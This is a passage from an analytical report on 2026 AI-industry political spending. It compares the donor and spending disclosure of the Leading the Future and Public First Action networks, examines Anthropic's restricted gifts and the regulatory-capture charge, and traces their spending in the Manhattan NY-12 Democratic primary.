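It is much harder to find out whom the network pays. Super PACs must report the recipients and purposes of their spending, but in May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that both arms were hiding theirs. According to the group's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big reported that 96.8% of its payments, over $6.4 million, went to one new company, Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission reported that 94.4% of its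 payments, over $4.1 million, went to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the advertising began. Both listed mail centres as their official locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

The watchdog argues that the two companies exist only on paper and pass the work to established firms, and that the super PACs should have named those firms. It suggests that the firms may have wanted to avoid bad publicity or feared losing clients in one party if they openly worked for both. The Intercept reported that by late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

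The complaint remains unproven, and the FEC had too few commissioners to act on it during the campaign. If the complaint is correct, the arrangement hides contractors rather than donors, so it leaves voters better informed than an anonymous gift would. But it also makes it harder to check whether a super PAC shares contractors with a candidate it is supposed to be independent of.

The network's least transparent part is Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that received $5 million from Leading the Future in 2025 and has not named its other donors. Together the two groups ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed several anonymous accounts on X that an outside contractor had run for Build American AI. Build American AI admitted this in June 2026. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being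 consistently candid about Leading the Future* calls them "sock puppet" accounts, meaning that their owner pretends to be someone else. Readers of the posts could not have known that a political group was behind them. This is a clearer failure of disclosure than the missing names of advertising firms.

### How separate is OpenAI?

OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, that it had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate and that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future "in a personal capacity". It said that it neither directed the network nor had "visibility into their operations", and it criticised political groups that use fake grassroots campaigns.

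The statement did not mention the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, in creating the network. Lehane had earlier helped set up Fairshake. Transformer reported that he was one of several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, and that people in AI policy believed he had picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked. An OpenAI spokesperson said the founders had consulted Lehane at the start and that he had "no current involvement".

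Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had ever paid for the network. Leamer may have used the company's name as shorthand for its president, but outsiders cannot check because Build American AI's donor list is private. Transformer's publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, but the article quotes Leamer's messages and includes the denials.

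OpenAI's statement and most of this reporting could both be true, because a company can help start a group and later have no control over it. OpenAI and the group have also differed on policy at times. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a strong AI safety bill in Illinois, while another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Build American AI endorsed the bill only after it passed.

The distinction between Brockman and OpenAI affects who is responsible for the network, but has less bearing on whether its donors could gain privately. Rozen (2026) points out in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* that federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits by slowing the release of new models. As a co-founder of OpenAI, Brockman would have an interest in avoiding that whether he or the company gave the money.

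### The case for Leading the Future

Leading the Future's defenders say that it wants one set of national rules. An AI company usually offers the same model in every state, so a strict law in New York or California can affect people whose own representatives never voted on it. This is a democratic argument for leaving the decision to Congress, which voters in every state elect. Following different state laws also costs more than following one national law, and a small company may struggle with legal work that a large one can easily afford.

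The network's second argument is about China. Collin McCune, who leads government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said at the launch that with the wrong policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with American economic strength and national security. Brockman denies that his donations are meant to oppose all rules. "Being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation," he wrote in 2025.

These arguments would be more convincing if the network had worked as hard on the content of a national law as on stopping state ones. NOTUS called "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking state AI laws. A proposed ten-year ban on such laws, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported, failed in the Senate in 2025 after opposition from both parties. Even after the network accepted the New York and Illinois laws, it kept funding candidates who opposed strict regulation.

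### Who moved first

Leading the Future also presents itself as a counterweight. When it launched, Vlasto and Moffatt said that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and create a patchwork of rules, and that their network would be "the counterforce".

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress and used to work on public policy at Google, broadly agrees with them. He argued in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Without that support, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily".

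The argument over state laws began before the super PACs. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for advanced AI. OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version. The governor vetoed the bill, and Anthropic then endorsed other state bills.

Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, launched in August 2025. In September, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reportedly said that the company was working on its own super PAC strategy, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. Public First followed later that year, and Anthropic announced its first $20 million in February 2026. Digital Journal reported that the prospect of another Fairshake had "spooked" the company into joining.

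Kovacevich may therefore be right about the motive, but Leading the Future did not respond with the same tactic Anthropic had used. Anthropic had argued for laws that elected officials could reject, as a governor did with SB 1047. Leading the Future threatened to remove politicians who voted for such laws. If supporting a bill counts as starting the conflict, any industry facing regulation can call its election spending self-defence.

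The safety donors went second, but that doesn't excuse everything they did. By late June 2026, super PACs that favoured stricter rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections, against $22 million from groups on Leading the Future's side, according to Rogelberg. The Manhattan primary was also the only race so far in which the two sides had fought each other. In other races, the safety donors had no hostile advertisements from their rivals to answer. For example, Axios found that the Public First network had spent about $1.6 million to support Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, in her primary.

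Safety donors can argue that the threat was national. A reserve of tens of millions of dollars may worry a candidate in North Carolina before any of it reaches the state, and Carson told NOTUS that Public First wanted to free candidates from that fear. This is a reasonable answer to the Fairshake method, which relies more on reputation than on spending in any particular race. But it sets no clear limit on counter-spending, since a national threat could justify spending on any candidate. Some people reject the idea that such counter-spending can be legitimate. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from the watchdog Campaign Legal Center, counts the leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic among the "incredibly small group" of corporations, executives and investors buying political influence, regardless of which side started.

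## Public First Action: disclosure and Anthropic's interest

The safety campaign's donors are harder to identify than Leading the Future's because most of their money passed through Public First Action, which does not disclose its donors. Brad Carson founded the group in November 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, but Anthropic's money could not legally pay for the election advertisements that many journalists attributed to the company.

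### Anthropic's restricted $40 million

Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February 2026, and early coverage treated the gift as campaign money. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* described the recipient as part of "the flagship AI safety political fundraising operation". Bloomberg and the Washington Post also assumed the company was funding super PACs. Neither Anthropic nor the group corrected this coverage for two months.

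In April a spokesperson said Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the company disclosed this only when the site asked whether the gift broke the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Its original announcement had been vague on the point.

The misunderstanding probably helped the safety donors. Leading the Future relies on a reserve large enough to frighten candidates. Public First's seemed large enough to reassure them, so politicians could support AI safeguards in the belief that a fast-growing company would pay to defend them. Transformer feared that without Anthropic the group would be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". That fear proved wrong, although other donors paid for the campaign spending. Jobs and Democracy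 alone had spent $18.5 million on races by 1 December, according to Transformer's campaign finance tracker.

On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million and described the restriction more broadly, saying that neither gift could be used to influence an election for "federal, state, or local office". In late June, Fortune (2026) had still referred to "two AI companies that had just spent $27 million" on a seat in Manhattan, although by their own accounts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had spent anything on it.

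A restricted gift can still help a group's election work indirectly. If Anthropic pays for the polling, the policy staff and the general advertising, the group can save its unrestricted donations for candidates.

The tax limit on a 501(c)(4)'s election work, usually understood as just under half of its spending, adds to this effect. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education and has no other non-election costs, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Without Anthropic's money, those donors would have to fund a similar amount of education themselves for the group to spend as much on elections. Anthropic's description of its gifts can therefore be accurate even though the gifts make more election spending possible.

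The line between education and election work is also unclear. One of the group's advertisements said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him in support of AI safeguards. Because it did not tell anyone how to vote, it does not necessarily count as political activity under the IRS definition. The FEC's profile of the nonprofit, *Public First Action Inc*, lists it as a filer of electioneering communications, which are broadcast advertisements that mention a candidate shortly before an election. The public does not know whether Anthropic's money paid for any of these advertisements.

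### Where the election money came from

Public First Action sent its super PACs $50,000 on 24 December 2025 and $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February. The dates come from Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in Molly White's database of tech money in politics. Anthropic had barred this use of its gift, so the money must have come from other donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* drew that conclusion in April, when the filings came out, and noted that the group had named none of them.

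The amount from undisclosed donors kept growing. By 30 September the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, about three-quarters of everything that super PAC had raised, and $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Its gifts to these two committees alone totalled $16.4 million, about three times the figure Transformer had criticised.

Some donors gave to a super PAC under their own names rather than to the nonprofit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First on 4 May. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $3.41 million in receipts from April to June. About 93% of that came from Amodei and five other Anthropic employees. The committee transferred $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy in four payments between 22 May and 12 June.

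Public First filed that report late on 15 July, three weeks after the Manhattan primary in which Jobs and Democracy spent most heavily. The timing was legal, but primary voters could not have learned from the report that Anthropic's chief executive had helped pay for the campaign.

Amodei gave the money personally, just as Greg Brockman gave to Leading the Future personally. If Brockman's position at OpenAI is relevant to judging his gift, so is Amodei's position at Anthropic to judging his. Personal donations are easily mistaken for company donations. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Public First had received $5,000 from OpenAI, but the filing shows that the money came from a member of OpenAI's technical staff.

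By June Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, which is the largest figure and the hardest to check. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that none of the new money came from Anthropic. If the total is right, Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of it, and about $60 million had come from others. The donors the super PACs had named by then accounted for only a few million dollars.

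Outsiders do not know how much of the $80 million the group could spend on elections. When Carson earlier gave a figure of nearly $50 million, Transformer asked whether it referred to the nonprofit or the super PACs, and a spokesperson did not answer. At the end of June, the three super PACs held about $1.8 million in total, compared with Leading the Future's $31 million. The safety donors' reserve was in the nonprofit, where voters and opponents could not see its size.

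### Confirmed, denied and rumoured donors

When the group launched, the New York Times cited anonymous sources in naming several wealthy people who seemed to be involved. Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck* repeated three of the names: Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Times also mentioned donors loosely tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

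When the effort launched, Moskovitz's representative told Gizmodo that neither he nor his philanthropic organisations were funding it. That is the only direct evidence about him, and it does not rule out a later gift. The claim that Omidyar is a funder rests on the anonymous sources. Clark's company gave, but that does not show that Clark himself did. Transformer's tracker does not list any of the three among the leading donors to Public First or Jobs and Democracy, but any of them could have given to the nonprofit without the public learning of it.

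Moskovitz's name comes up partly because he and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Fox News noted their role in a hostile article about the organisation's other grants. For about a decade, Coefficient Giving has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research and AI policy organisations. Many of the ideas behind the safety donors' campaign, and some of the people, come from the field it helped build.

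Funding a field of research is different from funding a super PAC, so the connection does not show that Coefficient Giving also funded the election campaign, though it makes the question reasonable. The couple's history as political donors does not show it either. They promised $20 million to Democratic groups in 2016 and became the third-largest donors of that election cycle, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative research project.

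The confirmed donors are less famous. Besides the Anthropic staff, Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Public First $500,000. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000.

The allied groups have different backers. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, identifies Chris Larsen, the cryptocurrency billionaire who co-founded Ripple, as the funder of the super PAC You Can Push Back. Guardrails Alliance, which spends against candidates the AI industry supports, is backed by AI workers and by the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. The latter two organizations have many members, who elect their leaders, so they come closer than Larsen or Amodei to the kind of countervailing power that Andrias and Sachs have in mind.

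### Should a transparency campaign name its donors?

Public First Action puts "Accountability and Transparency" at the top of its policy agenda for AI companies. The site Transformer found it ironic that such a group should run what it called a "dark money" vehicle, but accepted that transparency about models and transparency about donors have different purposes. The first helps the public judge whether a model is dangerous, while the second helps to prevent corruption and shows voters who is trying to persuade them. In both cases, though, outsiders need facts that only the organisation has.

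Transformer's argument, which does not depend on the charge of hypocrisy, is that a private donor list becomes a problem when a group funds super PACs, whose donors would otherwise be public. It had no great objection to private lists at groups that only hold events or run polls. In April, Public First Action was the only AI group that funded super PACs while keeping its donors private.

The group declined to discuss its donors. Cohen, who had given under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is, and a group that refused to use a legal method open to its opponents might raise less money. But a practice being common doesn't help voters find out who is paying. The Campaign Legal Center sees arrangements of this kind as a reason for stronger disclosure laws.

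The standard arrangement is legal only if the nonprofit gives its own funds to the super PAC; a donor may not contribute in the nonprofit's name. *Statement of Reasons*, by FEC commissioners Broussard and Weintraub, discusses a complaint that two 501(c)(4)s had given to three super PACs on behalf of someone else. The available information indicated that Matt Cohler, who ran both nonprofits, may have been the real source. The FEC has not found that any donor used Public First Action this way, and without a quorum it could not have made that finding during the campaign. Nobody outside the group can check whether its large donors decide where their money goes.

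Fear of retaliation is a better reason for privacy. A safety donor might work for a company that opposes regulation, or run a business that depends on the federal government. White House officials have attacked Anthropic by name, and a donor could reasonably worry about being attacked too.

But the super PACs' filings weaken this argument. People who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave to them openly, in amounts from $5,000 to $250,000. These donors may have been the bravest, or the most secure in their jobs, so their example does not prove that everyone else was safe. Still, a junior engineer does not face the same risk as someone who can give $5 million. The group could protect the engineer and still name everyone who gave more than, say, $100,000. It could also report how many large donors it has and which industries they work in.

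Public First Action therefore discloses less than Leading the Future about where its election money came from. Leading the Future named the people behind almost every dollar its main super PAC received. Its disclosure of spending is weaker, because it has paid most of its advertising money to little-known companies that may be passing it on. By contrast, Public First's report for April to June lists its lawyers, accountants and a communications consultant.

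To judge an advertisement, a voter needs to know who funded it more than which firm filmed it. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, also has unnamed donors, and its use of fake accounts was more deceptive than keeping a donor list private. But Build American AI was not the network's main means of influencing elections, so its secrecy did less to hide who was paying for campaign advertisements.

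### What voters do with donors' names

Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, tested whether people respond differently to an outside group's attack advertisement when they know who funds the group. Participants who were given information about the donors supported the attacked candidate more than those who were not, apparently because they discounted the message once they knew which financial interests were behind it. The way the information was presented also seemed to make a difference.

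In *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), Dowling and Wichowsky also ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned participants to watch the same negative advertisement, sponsored by a candidate, a party or an independent group. Voters tend to punish candidates for attacking their opponents. They found that a candidate could avoid some of this punishment by leaving the attack to a party, and even more by leaving it to a group. The most likely explanation was that many viewers did not connect the candidate with the group's advertisement.

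Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, varied who sponsored an attack and what viewers were told about donors. Attacks from an unknown group were more effective than attacks from a candidate. When viewers learned about the group's donors, the two kinds of attack worked about equally well.

These results support the case for disclosure, with two complications for the AI networks. First, the studies concern attacks, and the Public First network mostly praised people. Only about 4% of the $23.3 million that Citation Needed had counted went to opposing a candidate. Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores more closely matches the experiments. Knowing the donor might still change how voters respond to praise, but these studies do not measure that.

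The other complication is that the experimenters gave participants the information, while real voters have to look for it. Someone who sees an advertisement from "Think Big" or "Jobs and Democracy" during a football match is unlikely to search an FEC database, so Leading the Future's better disclosure may have made little difference to most viewers. It matters more to journalists and opposing campaigns, who can find and repeat the names of its donors but could not do the same for the people who gave to Public First Action.

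### The regulatory-capture charge

Critics say Anthropic gives money because stricter rules would be good for its business. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or one company in it, shapes the rules to suit itself. Leading the Future's supporters similarly say that regulation entrenches the companies already on top.

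The charge can be right even if nobody at Anthropic is lying. Much of the cost of following a safety law does not depend on a company's size. Suppose testing, outside audits and security cost every covered developer $25 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.05% for one that takes in $50 billion. The expense would force the smaller company to raise its prices or spend less on research, but would have little effect on the larger one.

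Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require, such as testing its models for dangerous abilities and publishing the results. A law would cost it little extra, while competitors that had spent less on safety would have to catch up.

In its July announcement, Anthropic also supported tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. Both measures are aimed largely at China, whose developers compete with Anthropic and often give their models away. Anthropic presents the measures as national security policy, which they may well be, but they would also restrain its foreign competitors and protect its sales.

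Sacks has interests of his own, as an investor in technology companies and a backer of Innovation Council Action, another political nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. These interests do not make his argument wrong, and Anthropic's defenders still have to answer it.

Their best answer is that the laws Anthropic has supported mostly don't apply to small companies. Amodei pointed out in a 2025 reply to Sacks that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in New York's RAISE Act. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. The laws do cover OpenAI, Google and Meta, but these companies can pay for safety staff as easily as Anthropic can, so the laws are a poor way for Anthropic to gain an advantage over its main rivals.

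The exemption is less help to companies that have just outgrown it or soon will, and future laws may not include a similar one. Anthropic now says that transparency alone is not enough. Its proposed framework would require independent evaluation of models that could cause a catastrophe, and would give government a way to "slow or block" the release of dangerous ones. The burden on newcomers would depend on which models the framework covered. A new company with one product could fail while waiting for approval, but an established one could keep selling its older models.

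But the same power could be very expensive for Anthropic. A government that blocks dangerous models will probably start with the most capable ones, and Anthropic makes some of those. In 2026 it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, to a small group of cyber defenders. Under Anthropic's own proposal, officials could have imposed a restriction like that whether the company wanted it or not, and few companies ask for a regulator with the power to stop them selling their best product.

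Critics could reply that a company already holding back its models has a reason to want its competitors to do the same, since a law that applies to everyone removes the disadvantage of being cautious while rivals rush ahead. This is a real private benefit, but a company sincerely worried about a race to release dangerous models would ask for the same law. Support for such a law therefore doesn't distinguish self-interest from sincere concern.

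Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, argues that Anthropic's allies support several organisations that warn about AI. Readers of those warnings should know about any such ties, but shared backers do not make a warning false or show that Anthropic wrote it.

The company's leaders also give for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, found that Brown had given $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Shultz noted that Brown turned to Republican causes while the company was trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration. Brown may have been seeking political access, as many large companies and their executives do, or he may have become a conservative. Either way, gifts like this one make it harder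 to attribute all political giving by Anthropic's founders to concern about catastrophe.

### Telling conviction from self-interest

Evidence could at least partly show whether Anthropic would keep supporting strict rules if they began to hurt it.

The most useful evidence would be Anthropic's support for a rule that burdened it more than its competitors. A bill that based its requirements on how capable a model is would do this if Anthropic had the most capable model, and self-interest would not easily explain the company's support. It would count against the company if it asked for a lower revenue threshold that covered start-ups without an obvious safety reason, or for a licensing system that automatically approved models already on sale.

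Anthropic's private lobbying would also be revealing. Legislators and their staff see the amendments a company asks for, while the public mostly sees its announcements. If Anthropic called for independent testing in public but privately asked for exceptions that suited its own products, the critics would have a strong case. If Anthropic or the legislators published its proposed amendments, they would be better evidence of its position than any statement of principle.

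When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the bill so that the state would punish companies for catastrophes instead of enforcing safety standards before any harm occurred. Two years later, it wanted government to be able to block a model before release. Anthropic explains the change by saying that models have become much more capable, which its own results with Mythos support. A critic would say that it opposed strong government powers when it was smaller and came to favor them once it was a leading company. Choosing between these explanations would require seeing what Anthropic does if it falls behind its competitors. If it believes in the danger, it should still want the strongest models to be tested, including its own.

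The same questions apply to the other donors, but they are harder to answer because the donor list is private. Someone who gave $5 million to Public First Action might be a retired programmer with no investments in AI, who would have little to gain from the group's victories, or an early investor in Anthropic, who might gain a great deal. By June, the group had raised about $60 million from donors other than Anthropic. It would not identify these donors, yet it was asking the public to trust their motives.

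## The Manhattan primary: both sides spend on one seat

The two AI networks opposed each other directly in New York's 12th district, which covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. It has the highest income per person of any congressional district, according to WYSU. Its congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and Democrats win there so reliably that their primary on 23 June 2026 would almost certainly choose his successor.

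### Leading the Future picks its opponent

Alex Bores was a second-term state assemblyman when he entered the race in October 2025. He had been a data scientist at Palantir, a software company, and says he quit over its work on immigration enforcement. Democratic strategist Liz Smith recalled that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the AI industry went after him (Nguyen, 2026, *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*).

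The industry knew him as a sponsor of the RAISE Act. In November, a month before the governor signed the bill, Leading the Future announced it would try to defeat him, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*.

Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, began running attack ads in December. In January, Bores sent the group a cease-and-desist letter alleging that one ad made false statements about his work. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported that the group did not back down.

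### Four super PACs for Bores

Think Big had spent $1.1 million by 19 February, when Jobs and Democracy, the Public First network's Democratic arm, put its first $450,000 into the race. The figures come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Three other super PACs also backed Bores.

One of them, DREAM NYC, got about two-thirds of the $1.2 million it had raised by 3 June from Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic. He had given $290,000 by the end of March, according to Transformer, and gave another $500,000 in May. DREAM NYC's pre-primary report also lists $200,000 from a member of OpenAI's technical staff, so support for the group was not limited to Anthropic employees. Donors who gave too little to be listed by name had contributed $10 in total since January.

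DREAM NYC also raises a concern about coordination with the candidate. A super PAC that exists to elect one person can become a second campaign account with no cap on donations, and by early June DREAM NYC had supported only Bores. A spending notice from Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) shows that the two groups had the same treasurer. The shared treasurer is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because treasurers often serve several committees and super PACs are allowed to plan together if they leave the candidate out. Nguyen found that the Bores campaign carefully avoided talking about the Anthropic-aligned groups. Spending reports list only payments, so they could neither prove nor rule out contact with the campaign.

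Crypto billionaire Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent $3.3 million supporting Bores. Larsen said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who want regulation. He is also an investor in Anthropic, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*. His explanation fits the idea of a counterweight, but as an investor he could also gain personally if Anthropic benefits.

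Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favour of Bores, and evidence suggesting that Larsen's group, You Can Push Back, was behind them. The group declined to comment. If it did run the accounts, an ally of the safety donors used much the same deception that Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, admitted to in June.

Guardrails Alliance, the group backed by AI workers and two organisations with elected leaders, began spending in the final week of the campaign. Its co-founder Shaunna Thomas said it did not want to fight the industry "with money or another set of billionaires". The group spent $285,000, about 1.5% of what AI groups spent supporting Bores.

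### "Bought and sold"

At a televised debate on 4 June, Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, accused Bores of telling voters "half the story" about AI money. Lasher said Bores talked about the company trying to defeat him but not about Anthropic, "which is spending a million dollars to elect him", or the crypto billionaire spending $3.5 million. Izaguirre (2026) reports the exchange in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*.

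Lasher was right about Larsen's pledge but wrong about Anthropic itself, which says it barred the use of its gifts in elections. He was nearly right about Anthropic's staff, because in addition to Ziegler's gifts, Dario Amodei had given $1 million to the Public First super PAC a month earlier.

Lasher also had a billionaire backer. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg, for whom Lasher once worked, had already given $10 million to a super PAC called Stand for New York, almost three times as much as Larsen had pledged. According to the PAC's pre-primary report, Bloomberg was its only donor in 2026, and it had spent $8.7 million by 3 June.

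During one commercial break in the debate, three of the five advertisements were about Bores. Think Big's ad called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The other two supported him, and one used a robotic voice to portray the super PAC attacking him. A third candidate, Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

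Leading the Future made a similar charge. Josh Vlasto said the network had always predicted that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds "would spend millions to send Alex Bores to Congress". This is the regulatory-capture argument applied to one candidate, with an AI company's allies accused of buying influence over the person who might write its rules.

Brad Carson told Brown and colleagues that the contest between the two camps is "not like two billionaires fighting it out." He called them "two philosophical movements" that both have wealthy supporters, and said his side had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything.

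Carson is right that people sincerely disagree about AI and that Anthropic was not the only funder. But he did not say which organisations gave the $30 million, and a nonprofit can depend on a few rich people. The donors voters could identify in this race looked less like a movement; DREAM NYC, for example, received $10 in small gifts.

### Lasher's victory and the competing totals

Lasher won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Bores said the industry's donors had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" and had failed. He put their spending at over $10 million, but the public counts came to about $8 million.

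News reports gave very different spending totals for the race because they counted different groups and stopped counting on different dates. The largest total, in Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*, covers every outside group, including those with no interest in AI. Gizmodo also cited the advertising tracker AdImpact, which ranked the race second in ad spending among recent House primaries, at more than $26 million.

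| Published total | What it covers | Counted up to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.7 million | Four AI super PACs: $5.5 million for Bores, $4.2 million against | 4 June | Transformer |
| $21 million | Spending for Bores only, by five super PACs, as claimed by Leading the Future | Shortly before the vote | The New Republic |
| $23 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, for and against | After the vote | WYSU |
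| $27 million | AI super PACs: about $19.3 million for, $8.15 million against | Around primary day | Rogelberg; AInauten |
| $29 million | All AI and tech groups, for and against | After the vote | WYSU |
| Over $40 million | All outside groups | Around primary day | Gizmodo |

The $23 million probably leaves out Larsen, whose spending WYSU reports separately. Subtracting his $3.3 million from the $27.4 million behind the fourth figure leaves about $24 million.

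Leading the Future's figure of $21 million is harder to explain because it is higher than the other counts of spending for Bores. The network may have included Nuestro PAC, which had spent $2 million against Lasher by mid-June, according to Campaign Finance Dashboard's *Micah Charles Lasher*. That would make five groups and a total of about $21.3 million. Nuestro PAC would belong on a list of "Anthropic and its allies" only if AI donors had funded it, which the spending figures cannot show.

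The network also called all five groups "dark-money super PACs". The label was accurate for Jobs and Democracy, which got most of its money from a nonprofit with undisclosed donors, but not for DREAM NYC, which reported its large donors by name before the vote.

### When a counterweight weighs more

AI groups ultimately spent about 2.4 times as much for Bores as against him. But the safety donors trailed in spending for most of the campaign, so their defence of that spending as a counterweight is stronger than it looks from the final ratio alone.

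By March, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million against Bores and the safety donors about $600,000 for him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By 4 June, his supporters had spent slightly more than his opponents. Around 9 June, a notice from Think Big (2026) listed its total spending as $6.46 million. On the pro-Bores side, Jobs and Democracy had spent $3.9 million, DREAM NYC (2026) $1.67 million and Larsen at least $1.9 million, for a total of about $7.5 million.

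The gap between spending for and against Bores opened in the last two weeks of the race. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) lists about $4 million in spending for him between 15 and 22 June, and $71,000 against him. Jobs and Democracy bought television and newspaper ads, digital billboards and a billboard on a truck. By primary day, spending for Bores was $11 million higher than spending against him, and more than twice as much.

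Safety donors could defend the surplus by saying they did not know when Leading the Future would stop. It still had tens of millions in reserve, and Bores said it had pledged $10 million for this race. A group that waits to see its opponent's last purchase may find no advertising time left. That risk justifies some margin, but $19 million is almost twice as much as even the pledge.

The pro-Bores money also came from several groups with different donors. Each group may have thought its own contribution modest, so the total could have exceeded what any of them intended. But spending notices let the groups see each other's totals within a day or two, and they were free to plan together.

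Bores also faced Bloomberg's money. Spending for Lasher ($10 million) and against Bores ($8 million) came to about $18 million, while spending for Bores ($19 million) and against Lasher ($2 million) came to about $21 million. By that count, the two sides were nearly even. But Bloomberg was supporting a former aide who also wanted AI regulation, so his money didn't threaten politicians who favor regulation. A donor who wants to counter the AI industry can't easily count Bloomberg's gift as part of the spending to offset.

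Until about 10 June, the safety donors' spending was roughly a counterweight, but after that it was an attempt to win the seat. The donors may have thought a win would reassure politicians elsewhere more than matched spending would. Rogelberg quotes the trade group leader Adam Kovacevich, who said they wanted to be able to claim they had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". But that reasoning sets no clearer limit on spending here than it did in North Carolina, and it is close to Leading the Future's own.

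The district's residents had little control over this spending. The AI groups supporting Bores spent more than his own campaign did, and his campaign also relied on outsiders. When it had raised about $2.9 million, 12% had come from inside the district and a third from California, according to the website Legis1. Residents could vote against Bores, as most did, but they could not stop his wealthiest supporters from spending.

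### Did the attacks create the candidate?

Many observers thought Leading the Future had made Bores a contender by attacking him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash took him to "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin supports AI regulation and had reason to portray the attack as a blunder, but Chris Coffey, a strategist who supported Lasher, agreed with him. In *AI spending reshapes race* (2026), Coffey joked that he sometimes wondered whether the group attacking Bores was "in cahoots with him".

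The timing supports them. In a March poll by Public First Action, Bores had 20%, one point ahead of Lasher and two ahead of Schlossberg. The safety donors had bought few advertisements by then, so their money can't easily explain his rise. His own advertising can't either, because he bought none until 11 May, when he was already a front-runner, according to The Verge (2026). The attacks gave him national news coverage and a simple story about a local politician whom rich Trump donors wanted to destroy.

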